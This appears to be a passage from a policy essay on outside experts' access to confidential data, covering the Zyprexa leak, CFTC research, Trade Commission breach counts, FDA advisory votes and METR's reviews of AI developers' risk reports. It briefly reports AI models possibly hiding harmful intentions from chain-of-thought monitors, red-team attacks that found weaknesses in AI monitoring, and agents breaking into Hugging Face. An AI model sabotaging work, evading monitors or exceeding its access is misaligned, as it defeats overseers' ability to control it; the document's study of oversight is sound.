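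The court couldn't undo the leak. It ordered Gottstein to get the documents back, but some recipients refused to return them. In February 2007 Weinstein barred Egilman, Gottstein and the people who had kept copies from spreading them further. He didn't restrict newspapers or websites, or stop anyone from discussing the documents, and he conceded that copies might still be online. Gottstein appealed and lost. The opinion in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Gottstein* (Cudahy, 2010) opens by describing the "flouting" of a protective order. Egilman agreed to pay Lilly $100,000.

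In January 2009 Lilly pleaded guilty to promoting Zyprexa for unapproved uses and paid about $1.4 billion to settle criminal and civil claims. The plea suggests that some of what Egilman wanted to expose was important, but it doesn't show that the leak caused the penalty, because federal prosecutors had been investigating for years.

The order let people ask the judge to release a document, and Weinstein stressed that neither Egilman nor the other two men had asked. A legal commentator wrote in FindLaw's *A New York Times Reporter's First Amendment Civil Disobedience Claim* that the judge should never have sealed the documents, but that the leakers should have tried to change the order before evading it. Egilman's side complained that Lilly had marked all of its millions of documents as confidential.

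It's hard to say how a better order would have changed his behaviour. The threat of punishment didn't stop him, and it may generally work badly on experts who think secrecy is hurting patients. A quick way to send a safety warning to the FDA might have been enough for a more cautious expert, and would at least have weakened the excuse for going to the press. A simpler fix, which would have blocked the method he used, is to forbid experts to hand over any document in response to a subpoena until the owner confirms in writing that it has had time to object.

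### The futures regulator's economists

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price set now. It collects records of who traded what and when, and the law forbids it to reveal traders' positions or trade secrets. Its Office of the Chief Economist had long used such data for research and brought in academics as temporary employees, consultants and contractors. This resembled the FDA's appointment of outside experts, except that the CFTC's experts could publish. The office produced over 100 papers, each with a disclaimer that its conclusions were the author's own.

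Some of the work examined high-frequency traders, firms whose computers can place orders within fractions of a second. Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticises such firms, called two papers among the best on the subject because they used actual transaction data. In one, Andrei Kirilenko, the CFTC's former chief economist, and several academics measured the firms' profits. In the other, Adam Clark-Joseph found that some firms placed small, losing orders to learn how the market would react, and then profited from what they learned.

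In December 2012 lawyers for CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, complained to the CFTC that customers were worried because the agency had shared data with people who weren't its employees. CME alleged that the research might let outsiders work out traders' secret strategies, according to *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* (2013), a statement by the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group made up mainly of academics. The CFTC looked into the complaint for two days, then closed the research programme and banned its economists from publishing or presenting papers.

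The agency's chairman asked its inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of its management, to investigate. The CFTC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014) says the law allowed the agency to use confidential trading data for research. The investigators found mistakes in the paperwork for hiring some economists, but considered them merely administrative. No witness described any misuse of data, and the investigators didn't have enough evidence to conclude that anyone had broken the law.

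The investigators couldn't clear the economists either, because the CFTC as a whole had so few controls over who used or removed confidential data that nobody could be certain what had happened to it. In 2015 the CFTC Office of the Inspector General called the allegation "unsubstantiated", which is accurate but could easily mislead a reader into thinking the investigators had disproved it. Reliable logs would have helped whichever side was right, and if the economists had behaved properly, the CFTC might have been able to show it within weeks.

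By October 2013 the agency had allowed only three of 24 waiting papers to be published. It had held some of them for more than eight months, including papers that contained no confidential trading data. The inspector general accepted that someone needed to check whether a reader could combine published totals with public information to identify a trader, but called the delay unacceptable. The agency approved four more papers shortly before the final report in February 2014, and another five by the end of March.

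The closure did lasting damage. Themis Trading reported that the office went from 39 economists in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014. A professor also told the firm that similar research had stalled at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Young academics need publications to get jobs, and the inspector general warned that the CFTC was discouraging the experts it would need later.

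A follow-up review, summarised in the CFTC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2016), found some progress three years after the complaint. But the office under review was restricting potentially controversial research and struggling to fill vacancies, and it had not restored its visiting scholars programme. The inspector general recommended that the CFTC bring the programme back, set standard deadlines for reviewing papers and stop forbidding topics relevant to its work.

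CME was able to stop the research without proving a leak, because the agency couldn't refute its complaint from its records. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee suggested reducing the risk from leaks by restricting only recent data, since a trader's old positions reveal little about its current strategy. This would suit markets, where strategies change quickly, better than manufacturing, where a company may use the same secret process for decades. The CFTC again publishes papers by its staff economists and outside academics, and its *Collaboration with Researchers* page invites academics to email their proposals.

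## Official counts of breaches, and studies of whether expert advice is followed

The CFTC's records were too poor to prove or rule out a leak. The best official record of how well outsiders keep companies' secrets is probably the US International Trade Commission's notices about people who broke its protective orders. The commission has published one almost every year since 1991. The orders let lawyers and economists for one side of a trade case read the other side's confidential figures.

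### Breaches at the Trade Commission

The Trade Commission's notices for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 (October 2021 to September 2024) describe 23 completed investigations, and the Commission found at least one breach in each. The notices mention no investigation that cleared the people involved, so we can't tell how often the Commission follows up a report and finds no breach.

| Fiscal year | Cases with a breach | Private reprimands | Warning letters | What went wrong |
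|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 12 | 35 | Secrets in filed documents (7 cases); secrets open or sent to the wrong people (3) |
| 2023 | 9 | 15 | 9 | Secrets in filed documents (6); drafts or a link sent to the wrong people (2); old files kept and reused (1) |
| 2024 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Secrets in filed documents (3); a slide shown to the wrong people (1) |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 46 | Secrets in filed documents (16 of 23) |

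Most of these people were careless with a document they were about to file. In one 2022 case a paralegal hid the confidential figures by turning them white, but anyone who opened the PDF could recover them. In 2024 two law firms filed a joint brief with a confidential figure in a footnote. One of them then filed a corrected version from which a reader could still extract the figure. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the corrected brief stayed online for six days, and the firm also sent it to five people who worked for its client.

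The number of warning letters mostly reflects how many lawyers worked on a case. Two cases produced 31 of the 35 letters in 2022. In one of them, 18 lawyers had a chance to spot confidential information in a footnote before the firm filed the document, and none did.

A warning letter doesn't count as a sanction, although the Commission takes it into account if the same person breaks an order again. The heaviest penalty in any of the 23 cases was a private reprimand. Nobody lost the right to appear before the Commission, though its rules allow long bans, and permanent ones in some kinds of cases. The notices don't name the offenders. Such mild treatment seems reasonable for accidents that people mostly reported promptly, but it gives little idea of how the Commission would treat an expert who sold a secret.

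Only one of the 23 cases involved deliberate misuse of confidential material. Lawyers wanted to use an exhibit from a finished trade case in a related lawsuit, and were negotiating permission with their opponents. Four months before reaching an agreement, they drafted a court filing based on the exhibit and showed it to a colleague who had never signed the order. Their opponents refused permission for the filing. The lawyers told the colleague to remove the exhibit, but nobody checked, and the firm filed the document publicly with the exhibit still in it. The U.S. International Trade Commission accepted that the public filing was an accident, but did not accept that the earlier use of the exhibit was. It privately reprimanded two of the lawyers.

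Three of the cases involved outside experts. One expert copied a sentence from a confidential ruling into six reports for unrelated lawsuits, then waited more than a month before telling the Commission. An economist read confidential files for about two weeks before the Commission approved her application, because the lawyer in charge hadn't checked. An economic consultant put confidential prices on a slide and showed it at two meetings, then on a large screen at a public hearing. A Commission employee noticed and spoke to the consultant, who tried to collect paper copies from the audience.

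In at least seven cases the secrets reached the offending firm's own client, which is the outcome companies fear most because the client is often a competitor. One client could open 14 confidential files for a day because a contractor had ignored a lawyer's instructions. The notices record that the firm asked its clients to destroy the document in four of the seven cases, and that it received confirmations in two of those four. In another case the client sent back a bill that had revealed secrets. The notices do not show whether any client used what it saw.

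### How common breaches are

Twenty-three cases could be many or few, depending on how many people had access. The Commission (USITC) publishes some figures that help, though they don't match the breach counts exactly.

Fifteen of the 23 cases came from section 337 disputes, the unfair-import cases that often concern patents. USITC's *Number of New, Completed, and Active Investigations by Fiscal Year* (2026) lists 142 active section 337 investigations in fiscal 2022, 107 in 2023 and 108 in 2024. That is about four breach cases a year for every 100 active investigations. The yearly number of breach cases went from five to nine to one, so three years are too few to show a trend. The rate is also rough, because a dispute that lasts two years counts twice among the active investigations, and the Commission sometimes finishes looking into a breach long after the dispute has ended. The rate per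 reader must be much lower, because a single dispute can involve dozens of lawyers and experts.

The other eight cases came from import injury investigations, like the earlier example of the American pipe maker and its Korean competitors. USITC's *Revisions to Administrative Protective Order Forms and Applications*, a paperwork filing from around 2017, gives a three-year average of about 344 applications a year for access in these investigations. If that average held, there was roughly one breach case for every 130 applications.

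The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the Commission has become busier. It began 91 import injury investigations and reviews in fiscal 2025, according to USITC's *Annual Performance Plan, FY 2026-27 and Annual Performance Report, FY 2025*. It began 74 in fiscal 2016, on a slightly narrower count.

These figures cover an unusually experienced group. USITC's *Questionnaires Issued for Import Investigations and Institution Notices for Five-Year Sunset Reviews* (2017) describes the people who get access as mainly trade lawyers and the economic consultants they hire. Many of them work in firms with written procedures and support staff. An academic reading her first confidential file would have less to gain from a leak than a company's own consultant, but would be more likely to make a beginner's mistake. The colleague who failed to remove the misfiled exhibit had never worked on a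 section 337 dispute before.

### What the counts leave out

The notices exclude several kinds of breach that officials know about. If someone breaches a protective order in a section 337 dispute and this comes to light while the case is still before an administrative law judge, the judge deals with it. Commission employees don't sign protective orders, so a leak by one of them would go through the personnel system, and privacy law limits what the Commission can reveal about that. The Commerce Department issues and polices its own protective orders.

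Breaches that nobody notices are a bigger gap. In at least 13 of the 23 cases, an opponent, another party or a Commission official spotted the problem before the people responsible did. Opponents read each other's public filings closely and recognise their own clients' figures, so the system is good at catching mistakes in documents. It would be much worse at catching an economist who tells her client a rival's costs in conversation, which leaves nothing for an opponent to find.

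Even mistakes in documents can go unnoticed for a long time. One firm filed 79 exhibits without marking them as confidential, and they sat on the Commission's public website for about 15 months before the firm learned that lawyers in an unrelated lawsuit had found them. The firm then spent over 1,000 hours trying to repair the damage. Another firm kept files it should have destroyed. A lawyer there who had never signed the order used one as a template in a different case and so disclosed secrets to the opposing lawyers. The firm reported this and said it had destroyed everything, but about five years later it found more of the old files in a misnamed folder.

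So experienced readers rarely make mistakes serious enough for the Commission to record, and when they do, the cause is nearly always carelessness. The counts don't measure how often people misuse what they remember. If the Commission couldn't detect this misuse, its notices would look the same whether it happened often or never.

The Commission has tightened some of its terms. Since July 2024, applicants in import injury cases have had to promise not to put confidential figures in a shared folder or cloud service that unauthorised people can open. In section 337 disputes, anyone who has signed an order must tell the Commission at once, in writing, if a subpoena or other formal request seeks the material. This second rule addresses the method used in the Zyprexa leak, although someone determined to leak could fail to report the request.

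The law on what counts as confidential is also changing. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *In re United States* that the Trade Commission may not automatically treat every answer to its questionnaires as confidential. The Commission then asked the public how to change the forms (USITC, *Notice of Request for Extension of a Previously Approved Information Collection*, 2026). If fewer answers qualify for protection, the number of recorded breaches may fall even if readers are no more careful.

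### Committee votes and FDA decisions

Companies worry mainly about leaks, but the public has more reason to care whether officials listen to the experts they give access to. The best statistics on this come from the FDA's advisory committees, because their members usually vote in public and anyone can look up the agency's later decision.

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross studied every FDA advisory committee meeting from 2008 to 2015. Committees voted at 376 of them. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements the FDA was stricter than the committee, for example by turning down a product that the members had favoured, and in the rest it was more lenient.

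The FDA was more likely to disagree with a committee when its members were divided. It also disagreed more often about safety measures for products already on sale than about approvals. Press coverage, speeches by members of the public and committee members' conflicts of interest had no detectable effect on whether the FDA disagreed.

C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) studied only prescription drugs in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*. Across 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, the FDA's action matched the committee's vote 88 percent of the time. The FDA granted approval after 97 percent of votes in favour of a new drug, but withheld it after only 67 percent of votes against one.

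These results seem to conflict. Zhang and her colleagues found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers when they disagreed, while in the later study the FDA nearly always granted approval after a favourable vote and often did so after an unfavourable one. The results differ partly because the earlier study included medical devices and many safety questions. Timing may also matter, because a company whose drug the FDA rejects can run another trial and apply again. If the committee liked a drug that was rejected this year and approved three years later, a study of first decisions would record a disagreement, while one that looked further ahead would record agreement. Similarly, some of the drugs approved after an unfavourable vote may have had better evidence by then.

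In May 2025 the FDA's cancer drug committee voted five to four against a bladder cancer treatment made by UroGen, and the FDA approved it about three weeks later. With a vote that close, the agency could reasonably say that its advisers hadn't given it a clear answer. Its approval of Aduhelm, which had almost no support from the advisory committee, is a better example of the agency overriding its experts.

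### Fewer meetings

The FDA has been asking its advisory committees for advice less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012, and only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings at which members voted on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The pandemic may have lowered the counts for 2020 and 2021, but they were already falling before it.

Since 2007 the law has required the agency to consult a committee before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, but the agency can skip the meeting if it gives its reasons in the letter announcing its decision. An expert committee may have little influence if officials rarely consult it, even if they follow its advice nine times in ten.

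In 2025 FDA leaders began to defend holding fewer advisory meetings as a policy. The agency cancelled the March meeting where its vaccine committee would normally have advised on the following winter's flu strains, and chose the strains without it. That September the head of its drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to move away from committees that vote on individual drugs because he didn't think they were needed. He left the agency in November. The FDA had also started publishing its drug rejection letters. These are useful to outsiders, but they contain only the agency's reasoning and appear after the decision.

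The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, held public discussions with experts the agency had picked, on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. These panels were not advisory committees. In November 2025, four months after the panel on hormone treatment, the FDA announced that it would remove the most serious warnings from those products. If the panel counts as expert advice, the FDA followed it closely, but critics had complained that the agency invited mostly people who already agreed with it.

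### Financial ties and votes

Conflict-of-interest checks assume that money affects judgement. Genevieve Pham-Kanter tested this in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) by comparing the votes of drug committee members who had declared a financial interest with those of members who had none. She used 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011.

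Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members with no ties. That would raise an even chance of supporting the company to about 60 percent. The odds were nearly five times as high for members who had sat on that company's advisory board and no other's, which would raise an even chance to about 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

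The ties may not have caused the votes. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already believes in its drug. The study also covers only members the FDA allowed to vote, so it can't show how the people with the largest conflicts would have voted. And a bias in individual votes doesn't necessarily change a committee's decision. In a 2006 *JAMA* article, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing the members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any of them.

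Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a consultant who has worked for every company in a field is less likely to favour one of them than a consultant with a single client. But she could also pass one company's secrets to more competitors, so companies may be least willing to let her read their confidential files.

### Agreement and influence

None of these studies shows how often a committee changed an FDA decision. Members may agree with the FDA because its briefing paper persuaded them. The committee and the FDA may also be responding to the same evidence. If a drug clearly works, the committee will vote for it and the FDA will approve it, as it would have without the meeting.

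To measure a committee's influence, a researcher would need to know what officials intended before the vote. The briefing paper sometimes contains a hint, but staff often avoid taking a position in it, and the senior officials who make the final decision may disagree with them. Comparing drugs that went to a committee with drugs that didn't would be misleading, because the FDA tends to send committees the difficult ones.

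The studies provide even less evidence about confidential files. Most of the votes followed public meetings, where members often see nothing secret. None of the researchers compared committees that had read secret data with committees that hadn't, and no other study seems to have isolated that effect. The statistics are therefore evidence of how an agency treats open advice from people it chose, on questions it wrote. An expert who found a problem in a secret file would know something the public didn't. Officials might take her more seriously for that reason, but they would also find it easier to ignore her quietly.

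There is better evidence that regulators' files can change an expert's conclusions. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA considered only 51 percent positive. The journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

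Adding unpublished trial results doesn't always make a drug look worse. *Effect of Reporting Bias on Meta-analyses of Drug Trials* (Beth Hart, Andreas Lundh and Lisa Bero, 2012) took 41 published estimates of how well various drugs worked and added trial results that the FDA held but nobody had published. The drug looked less effective in 19 cases and more effective in 19, and the estimate stayed the same in three. Both studies show what doctors had been missing, but the FDA already had the fuller data, so they can't show whether outside experts with the same files would have led the agency to a different decision.

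## Voluntary outside access to AI developers' confidential material, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, several AI developers have voluntarily let outside evaluators read confidential reports, question staff and test unreleased models, with no involvement from regulators. Each developer chose its evaluators and agreed with them on what they could see and publish. As under Senior's clean team contract, the weakness is that the company can withhold what it likes. But the evaluators read much the same kind of material that a regulator receives in a frontier AI notice, so their experience is the closest available test of whether an outsider could check one.

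Most of the published record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and reviews developers' safety claims. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

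### The first sabotage review

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on "sabotage risk", the risk that an AI model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The model might, for example, hide a weakness in code it writes or tamper with its successor's training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible.

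METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access METR had. A small METR team received the complete report and a copy showing Anthropic's planned redactions, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also provided a draft of its internal review, samples of data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds.

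METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on and asked whether it could confirm each one. Several concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If they also penalise a model during training for writing such intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which would make the monitoring much less useful.

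Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An expert who could only read the report would probably have missed this, because the mistake came to light when someone asked Anthropic's staff to check a specific claim.

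Some of METR's other checks were limited. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had gone into each new model.

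Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. The two organizations had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaked secrets and was not being asked to approve the conclusions.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions publicly, and METR's response is an early example of a redaction statement. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed the public's interest fairly, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data, which METR agreed competitors could use.

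Only the redactions about how much Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models mattered to METR's own conclusions. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the missing material. Anthropic added a note saying that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details about Opus 4.1, but it did not disclose the estimate or the details, which METR thought was appropriate. Readers of the public version could at least see where the gap was, and that an outsider who had seen the material considered the omission reasonable.

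METR accepted that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that the model might have learned to pursue bad goals without ever writing about them. The final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, so METR's published verdict was on a report it had helped to correct.

### What a redaction statement leaves out

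In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of the report, so readers could compare its verdicts before and after Anthropic's revisions.

Anthropic had redacted five passages, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked the reason given for each. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, but METR reported that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, but that the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

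Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. It downgraded another, about whether training tasks had rewarded power-seeking, after Anthropic described further scans of those tasks.

Other answers were less reassuring. The scans had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these tasks were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reduced METR's worry about its abilities. But METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

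None of this appeared in Anthropic's report, and METR did not assess whether it should have. A redaction statement covers the text that a company blacks out, but it doesn't normally cover facts that the company never included. Some of the facts missing from Anthropic's report affected METR's judgement more than the five redacted passages did.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A regulator who received the same report before the model's release would not have had that evidence.

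### A section that failed the test

METR made its firmest criticism in May 2026, after reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe in this way. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

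Much of the problem was an internal survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR had run its own tests and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes, but it advised readers to rely on the original review.

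In the section, Anthropic summarised the results of internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey but kept the underlying evidence private, so there were no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but it didn't review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A developer could therefore withhold far more by summarising its evidence than by blacking out a few lines, and get less scrutiny.

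### From a veto to a right to redact

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It tested models the companies used internally, read the models' chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. For the public report, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to METR's posts, as reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes one redaction statement for all four companies, according to which nothing METR had to leave out was important to its conclusions, apart from the gaps noted in the text.

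Some of Anthropic's other agreements gave it more power. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. The three METR researchers made minor edits after hearing from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

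A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows the company could block the whole review may write more gently. Nothing suggests that this happened here. But a blocked review would leave no public trace unless the evaluator was free to announce it, so nobody can judge a veto's effect from the published reviews.

By the time this review appeared on October 20, 2026, Anthropic had announced different terms for its closest work with METR. On November 5 METR published two more reports about the company. Anthropic could redact non-public information from both, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The longer of the two, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the last in the table below. METR's summaries of its March and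 May reviews don't mention whether Anthropic could have blocked them.

| Review | What METR saw | Company's power over METR's text | What METR reported about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Complete report, internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | Review before publication; Anthropic changed nothing | Small, marked in place, justified on balance |
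| METR, March 2026, sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Complete report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Not given in the summary | Five passages, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
| METR, May 2026, automated research | The report and some non-public material | Not given in the summary | No specific redactions to assess; METR did not review the evidence left out |
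| METR, February to March 2026, four companies | Internal models, their chains of thought, non-public evidence | Approval of which non-public evidence METR disclosed | Nothing important missing except where noted |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither | None |
| METR, November 2026, pace of AI research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

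### The November assessment

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. If AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the work further, progress could keep accelerating and leave less time to deal with the dangers.

METR's access to Anthropic's confidential material was the deepest in the table. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the figures included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR didn't ask to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests,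 but it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. The team was very uncertain, and wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

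Readers can see part of the reasoning. Using an index that combines scores from many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or the company tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

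The public evidence is compatible with both almost no acceleration and a nearly threefold one. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide, so it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

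The missing evidence wasn't necessarily more alarming than the rest. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. A second opinion is most useful for ambiguous evidence like this. Outsiders lose little by taking METR's word for a clear test result, but when the evidence is ambiguous they have to trust METR's judgement of how much weight each piece deserves. METR conceded that outsiders were relying on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

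The estimate of AI's own contribution is even harder to check. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of it, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up experiments in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for a training run.

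Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

Anthropic has a better argument for secrecy than most companies do. A drug maker loses money if a rival copies its purification step, but if several developers copy a faster way to improve AI, the danger that METR was investigating could get worse. But the argument also suits Anthropic, which would want to keep the same details from competitors even if AI were harmless. In its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR said it found the redactions reasonable on balance. In November it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

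### What the public version left out

The other report of November 5 reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had published one version and given METR a fuller private one, so METR could compare what the company told the public with what it wrote internally.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same claim to investors that month. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly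 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the "early warning threshold" by then. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

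Anthropic's public sentence left out that the company thought it might already be above two, though the sentence wasn't false, since its best estimate was below two. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was still short of the line, when the private version showed that it was too close to tell. This is strong evidence for giving outsiders both the confidential filing and the public summary, because neither document would have revealed the problem alone. Finding it didn't require access to Anthropic's computers. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review and apparently let readers see some of its private wording, but they had to wait until November, nearly three months after the public report.

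The August and November figures measure different things. Anthropic's factor described how much AI was speeding up its research, while METR's estimate of twice the old pace covered improvement in the models from all causes. If AI did account for 80 percent of the acceleration, it would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It considers expertise and independence essential, and independence includes holding no shares in the company under review.

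Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the pledge is not a licence condition.

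OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four embedded evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter, because the company may already be using a newer model by the time a report appears.

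Short visits had already exposed weaknesses in monitoring at both companies. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found a number of new weaknesses. California's voting machine review also found flaws by letting specialists attack a system instead of only reading the manufacturer's description.

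METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's two investigators and a Redwood researcher spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. Earlier public accounts had come only from the parties involved.

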